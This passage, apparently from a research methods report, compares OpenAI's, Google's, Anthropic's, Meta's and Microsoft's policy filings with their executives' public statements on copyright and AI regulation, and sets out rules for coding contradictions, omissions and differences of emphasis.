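| OpenAI's request | Option 2, with three conditions | Preserve fair use |
| OpenAI's main reason | Attract investment and do better than the EU | Keep ahead of China |
| Google's request | Option 3, with an added exception for commercial research | Preserve fair use and text-mining exceptions |
| Google's main reason | Growth and investment, with choice for rights holders | Avoid long negotiations with rights holders |

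OpenAI asked both governments for roughly the same freedom to train on copyrighted works without permission for each one. Its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), which includes the full response, suggests that developers should use lawfully obtained copies, keep those copies for training only, and take reasonable steps to prevent infringing outputs. These conditions are consistent with the US request because Britain was considering a new exception whose terms were still open, while OpenAI wanted the United States to keep a doctrine it already had.

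The reasons were much less similar. OpenAI built its US case on competition with China, but did not mention China in its answers on the UK options. There it presented the EU as the rival and said Britain could become "the AI capital of Europe". It also used American law as an example, writing that fair use had helped make its $500 billion Stargate data-centre project possible. Later in the same filing, it called itself a "medium-sized" challenger and warned that Option 3 would favour the largest technology companies.

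OpenAI's emphasis also changed between its UK filings. In December 2023 it told the Lords that it led the industry in letting creators opt out and looked forward to developing more ways to do so. Fourteen months later it opposed a legal right to opt out, partly because the EU's version had left developers unsure which opt-outs were valid. These positions are consistent, since a company can offer a voluntary opt-out and oppose a compulsory one, but a coder who read only the first filing would have predicted more support for Option 3.

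Google could have asked the UK for Option 2, as OpenAI did, but it asked for less. In a letter to Onwurah on the UK Parliament website, it called Option 2 "the most competitive option" but preferred an amended Option 3 because, it said, rights holders should have "choice and control". It wanted to add an exception for commercial research, and it opposed detailed disclosure of training data, which it said could expose trade secrets and help attackers. This counts as tailoring by the test used for the EU filings, because Google moved towards the UK government's stated preference but asked the US government for fair use without proposing an opt-out.

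Another possible explanation is that Google already had an opt-out tool. In September 2023 it launched Google-Extended, which lets website owners opt out of having their pages used to train its Gemini models. Ghahramani recommended opt-outs to the Lords that November, more than a year before the government made an opt-out its preferred policy. Option 3 would have required little change from Google and might have made its tool a model for the rest of the industry.

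A US filing in which Google discussed opt-outs directly would help to decide between these explanations. The US Copyright Office's inquiry into AI, which opened in August 2023, is the obvious place to look. Filings to that inquiry would also be closer in date to what Meta and Microsoft told the Lords about copyright.

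## Comparing filings with executives' public statements

A company's policy staff usually write its filings, while the public mostly hears from its chief executive. The best-known mismatch between a filing and an executive's statements is between two OpenAI requests made almost two years apart. Sam Altman asked the US Senate to regulate AI in May 2023, and OpenAI asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman's own public position had also changed by then. In the pairs below, which are closer in date, no filing opposes something the executive had recently urged, but several leave out what the executive urged or put it more weakly.

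### Matching a statement to a filing

Researchers should fix a pairing rule before they start looking for quotations:

1. The speaker must lead the company that filed, or its AI laboratory.
2. Both texts must address the same topic.
3. No more than about six months should separate them.
4. The researcher must read the whole statement, including any question that prompted it.

A six-month window is a compromise. A much shorter one would leave few pairs to compare, and a longer one would allow more time for changes of mind, new models and new governments to affect the comparison. Even six months can include an election, which the researcher should note.

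A pair can be consistent, or it can show one of three kinds of mismatch:

- A contradiction, when the filing opposes what the executive urged.
- An omission, when the filing is silent on it.
- A difference of emphasis, when both texts point the same way but one gives the topic more space, firmer wording or fewer conditions.

A company's filing contradicts its chief executive's call for compulsory testing if it opposes a testing law. If the filing doesn't mention testing, that is an omission, and if it says only that tests "could" become compulsory, the difference is one of emphasis. An executive who only warns of danger has not called for a rule, so a filing that opposes rules does not contradict the warning.

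The choice of statements can bias the comparison. *AI labs' statements on governance*, a collection on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers three laboratories and their leaders up to August 2023. Its compiler mostly chose quotations about safety, so a researcher who relied on it would overestimate how often the executives gave warnings. The nine pairs below have a similar weakness because they use prominent statements rather than a random sample. One person assigned the outcomes.

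| Executive's statement | Company's filing | Time between | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, US Senate, May 2023 | OpenAI, AI accountability, June 2023 | 4 weeks | Licences: consistent. New agency: omission. Outside audits: emphasis |
| Altman, US Senate, May 2025 | OpenAI, Action Plan, March 2025 | 8 weeks | Light regulation: consistent |
| Amodei, essay, October 2024 | Anthropic, Action Plan, March 2025 | 5 months | Speed of progress: consistent. Danger: emphasis, stronger in the filing |
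| Amodei, New York Times, June 2025 | Anthropic, Action Plan, March 2025 | 3 months | State laws: omission. Disclosure: emphasis |
| Hassabis, Guardian, October 2023 | Google, open weights, March 2024 | 5 months | Severe risk: consistent |
| Hassabis, CBS, April 2025 | Google, Action Plan, March 2025 | 5 weeks | Racing and safety: emphasis |
| Zuckerberg, open letter, July 2024 | Meta, open weights, March 2024 | 4 months | Openness: consistent |
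| Zuckerberg, essay, July 2025 | Meta, Action Plan, March 2025 | 4 to 5 months | Openness: emphasis |
| Zuckerberg, essay, July 2025 | Meta, EU digital rules, October 2025 | 11 weeks | Severe risk: emphasis |

### Altman and OpenAI

Altman testified to the Senate on 16 May 2023, 27 days before OpenAI filed with NTIA. According to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*, he proposed licensing and testing requirements for models before release, and suggested labelling and more global coordination. OpenAI's filing also supported licences, so its main request matched its chief executive's testimony.

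When a senator asked which rules he would write, Altman had also proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models. Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) has the transcript and written testimony needed to check the context of such remarks. OpenAI's filing never mentions an agency. OpenAI was also more hesitant there about outside checks, writing that independent assessments "may be increasingly valuable" but that it was unclear how to choose assessors and what to assess models against. The filing mentions content provenance, which includes labelling AI output, only as a subject for voluntary commitments.

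Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman told senators that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune reported. Eight weeks earlier, Lehane had proposed a "purely voluntary" federal partnership and no licences. Altman's testimony is consistent with that proposal and with OpenAI's October 2025 filing, which also falls within six months of the testimony. In the October filing, Lehane asked for help with workforce training and for federal agencies to adopt AI.

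OpenAI's position therefore changed in both speech and writing. The company had stopped calling for licences in its filings by December 2023. Altman's statements from that autumn and winter would show whether he stopped calling for them in public at about the same time or later.

### Amodei, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Anthropic cited Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in its Action Plan filing and borrowed his description of powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei thought such systems could arrive as early as 2026, and the filing gave a similar forecast of late 2026 or 2027. But the essay is mostly about the benefits of AI, while the filing begins with national security and biological weapons and puts more weight on danger. Amodei explained at the start of the essay that he usually talks about risks, a point that a short quotation can easily leave out.

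In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic had made no request about state laws in its March filing, which predated the moratorium proposal. Amodei also wanted a federal law requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test their models, whereas in March Anthropic had asked the administration only to "encourage" companies to share such information. In its July response to the finished plan, Anthropic called transparency standards a crucial next step.

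Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, but Google's policy staff write filings for the whole company, so his statements are less directly comparable with them. In October 2023 he told the Guardian that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. Five months later, Google told NTIA that developers should presumably not release some future models openly. The two statements are consistent, and Google's was more specific than Hassabis's.

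The 2025 interview and filing match less closely. Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that racing could lead some developers to cut corners on safety, and he wanted more coordination between companies and between countries. In its filing a few weeks earlier, Google had also asked for international coordination, but mainly so that companies would not have to repeat safety tests in every country.

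Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, repeats much of what Meta had told NTIA that March. Both argued that outsiders make open models safer by examining them and that closed models can leak or be stolen. A year later Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In its filing that spring, Meta had asked the government not to restrict open models. These positions are consistent, because a company can want to decide for itself what to release and still be careful about it.

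The same July 2025 essay is less consistent with Meta's EU filing. Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing the risks of superintelligence. Eleven weeks later, the company told the European Commission that systemic risks had "not materialised" and asked it to remove the duties meant to control them. Zuckerberg was writing about future systems and had not asked for any law, so the filing does not oppose anything he urged. But officials could not have learned from the filing alone that Meta's chief executive expected new dangers.

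### The charge that companies warn in public and resist in writing

Critics accuse developers of warning about AI in public and then resisting rules in writing. Platformer wrote that the companies were "clearly overjoyed" at the chance to ask Trump not to regulate them in any meaningful way. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* compares OpenAI's 2026 policy paper with SB 1047, the California bill the company lobbied the governor to veto in 2024. OpenAI's paper proposes auditing regimes and incident reporting, and SB 1047 contained versions of both.

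That comparison fails the six-month rule. The article also suggests, more sympathetically, that OpenAI objected mainly to a state regulating frontier AI. This fits the company's March 2025 filing, which asked for protection from state rules such as SB 1047. It fits less well with OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a June 2026 blueprint that proposed building a national framework from state frontier safety laws. OpenAI still wanted a single national standard in 2026, but it had become much more willing to model it on state laws.

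The weakest filings in the pairs above responded to broad consultations, so narrow questions do not explain their weakness. NTIA asked in 2023 about "self-regulatory, regulatory, and other measures", and OpenAI could easily have proposed an agency in its response. The Action Plan request covered all of AI policy, and Anthropic used it to propose a conditional duty to test models. Companies' defenders can more fairly cite narrow questions in the case of CAISI's 2026 request, which drew more than 80 substantive responses by Wallsten and Oh Lam's count. It concerned technical attacks on AI agents, so a company had little reason to use it to ask for a licensing law.

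Another defence is that policy staff write for a particular government. *More on Various AI Action Plans*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses one version of this defence, that OpenAI had understood what the Trump administration wanted to read. Mowshowitz replies that a company is still responsible for the signal it sends. He saw Google's filing as an ordinary attempt to suit its audience and Anthropic's as an attempt to do better without saying everything it thought. All three companies were writing for the same administration, so their audience cannot explain the differences between their filings.

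The defence probably explains some of the shared tone. It doesn't show that OpenAI's staff departed from Altman's views, because his testimony that May was much like the filing. But he was also speaking to a government audience then, so a better test would be an interview from the same months in which he discussed regulation with no officials present.

The most convincing reply is that executives can warn about a risk without supporting every rule meant to address it. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not commit them to supporting any particular law. NTIA's deadline for comments was 13 days later. In their filings, OpenAI supported licences, Anthropic asked for six separate duties, and Google wanted existing regulators to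 oversee AI in their own sectors.

This reply does not cover cases where an executive asked for something specific, as Altman did with licences and Amodei with disclosure. OpenAI's filing backed licences, while Anthropic's was softer than Amodei's later article. The pairs support only a milder version of the charge that companies oppose in writing what their executives urge in public. In five of the nine pairs, the filing leaves out something the executive had raised or is less demanding about it.

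An omission may have an innocent explanation. Meta's Action Plan filing did not contain the word "safety", but that same week the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which listed Meta as one of six members, asked the government to keep investing in the science of AI safety and security. The Forum's request is not Meta's own, but it makes it harder to conclude that Meta wanted the subject left out.

### Public calls for regulation in 2026

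In 2026, developers made their main proposals outside consultations. OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda on 3 June. A week later, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and not to block state AI laws unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOPs and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is the one in the EU's AI Act that Google wanted to raise and Meta wanted to remove. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that governments could block or deter the deployment of models that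 posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", and that fines would depend on a company's global revenue.

Hassabis had published his own plan by July. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that he, Altman and Amodei agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but differed on Washington's role. That difference matters for coding because a call for regulation can mean a law or rules the industry runs itself. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* (The Information). Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). In October, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the leading companies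 as creating a national structure to govern themselves.

The public warnings grew stronger in September. Altman and Amodei called their most advanced models dangerous and wanted regulation and independent testing before release, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Experts told the AP that the companies appeared to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules, and the story noted that both were preparing to sell shares on the stock market. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk distracted from present dangers, such as military uses of AI.

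Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years. Its filings support this, since it asked for binding duties in 2023 and a conditional duty in 2025. OpenAI instead pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models. Its filings would have been a weaker defence, because it had stopped asking for licences in them.

The calls continued into December. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which relays an Axios report, describes Amodei's proposal for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, a company's attempt to bend regulation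 to its own advantage.

None of these statements has a good match among the filings. The CAISI docket concerned the security of agents and closed in March, about six months before the September warnings. The closest written evidence is OpenAI's letters to Massachusetts lawmakers in August 2026, which objected to the AI safety language in a bill that Anthropic supported, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI had also recommended a requirement like one in an Illinois bill, so it was disputing the form of the rule. Coding only the objection would make OpenAI appear to resist in August what Altman called for in September.

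### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 is a harder case. Like OpenAI's 2022 paper to EU officials, it was confidential, so it does not count as a filing. It can still be tested the same way, because it came four months after the Framework and a company spokesperson said it represented the Framework's proposals. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that statement and much of what Politico found in the draft.

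| Topic | Anthropic in public | Draft bill, as reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Government can block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that severe harm is foreseeable and imminent | Emphasis: same power, heavier conditions |
| Evaluators | Detailed rules on independence, including random assignment | Evaluators register but need no licence, and developers may pay them | Emphasis: weaker safeguards |
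| State laws | No preemption unless federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal | Preempts frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Contradiction, if the draft is weaker than the proposal |

The first difference is larger than "emphasis" suggests. The Framework defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material". The draft would let the government act only on an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) also reports this threshold. Because the risk must be imminent, the draft would exclude a material risk that is years away. Coders should therefore record the conditions beside the outcome, as with any other conditional request.

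*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines the leaked text in more detail. The court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim's article is an opinion piece, but these criticisms rest on the text of the draft. He also credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

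The draft probably did not meet Anthropic's own condition for preemption. As reported, it would have overridden state laws even though it made blocking a model harder than the Framework did and had weaker safeguards for evaluators' independence. This is the closest any of these comparisons comes to a contradiction. However, it was an early discussion draft, and Anthropic did not defend all of it. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that promise.

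The critics disagree about the motive. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the bill "remarkably self-serving", while Hashim saw a company protecting itself from a government that had already targeted it. Both explanations are consistent with a high bar for blocking models, so we cannot tell from the bill's text which is right. The clearest mismatch came from a leak, so a comparison of published documents alone would have missed it.

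### The November 2026 comparison of five developers

In Tech Policy Press on 2 November 2026, Pielemeier and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison of what these companies want. The comparison is part of a project on public participation in AI governance. They closely read the major policy statements of five developers and sorted the positions into three areas: pacing, meaning whether to slow or stop frontier development; development, deployment and disclosure; and collective action, which covers relations between companies, states and countries. They link to a spreadsheet with their documentation and call the work an initial compilation that they will update.

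| Developer | Sources | Pacing | Outside checks | State and federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two company documents and an essay by Amodei | New agency that can test models and block releases | Most detailed rules on assessors' independence | No preemption by a weaker federal law |
| OpenAI | Policy agenda and an essay by Lehane | Build up CAISI; silent on power to halt releases | Independent audits in every state law | State laws as a bridge to a national standard |
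| Google | One policy paper | Developers certify major releases to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company follows its own process | No explicit position on preemption |
| Microsoft | One policy paper from 2023 | New regulator that licenses models and data centres | Tests as part of licensing | Criticises the current patchwork |
| Meta | One essay by Zuckerberg | No review before release; give government partly trained models | Not mentioned | Not reported |

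Pielemeier and colleagues consider pacing the most consequential disagreement. Anthropic and Meta are furthest apart, since Anthropic would let an agency block a release and Zuckerberg wrote that America could lose its lead if delayed by even a month. The companies are closer on other subjects. For example, both Anthropic and OpenAI want compulsory whistleblower protections across the industry.

The comparison codes public proposals rather than filings, which makes omissions harder to interpret. Nobody asked Zuckerberg about audits, so their absence from his essay is weaker evidence than an unanswered question in a docket. An essay signed by a chief executive also serves a different purpose from a policy paper written by staff, even at the same company.

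The companies' filings would change how two of the entries look. Microsoft asked for licences in both its 2023 paper and its filing to NTIA that June, so the two are consistent. But the company had softened that request by March 2024, so a reader of the comparison could mistake the licensing plan for its current policy.

Google's policy paper takes no explicit position on preemption, but its March 2025 filing asked for federal law to override state laws that affect frontier AI. The two documents are too far apart in time to count as a pair, so Google may have changed its mind. It may also have chosen to ask the government for preemption but leave the request out of a paper for the public.

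In a March 2025 filing, Anthropic wrote that America should remain "dominant over China". But according to Pielemeier and colleagues, the proposals in its 2026 essay include possible coordination with China, such as a treaty to slow AI self-improvement, modelled on the Cold War talks that limited nuclear weapons. The two positions can be compatible, since the United States sought both an advantage over the Soviet Union and treaties with it. Anthropic may also have changed its policy in the 18 months between the filing and the essay.
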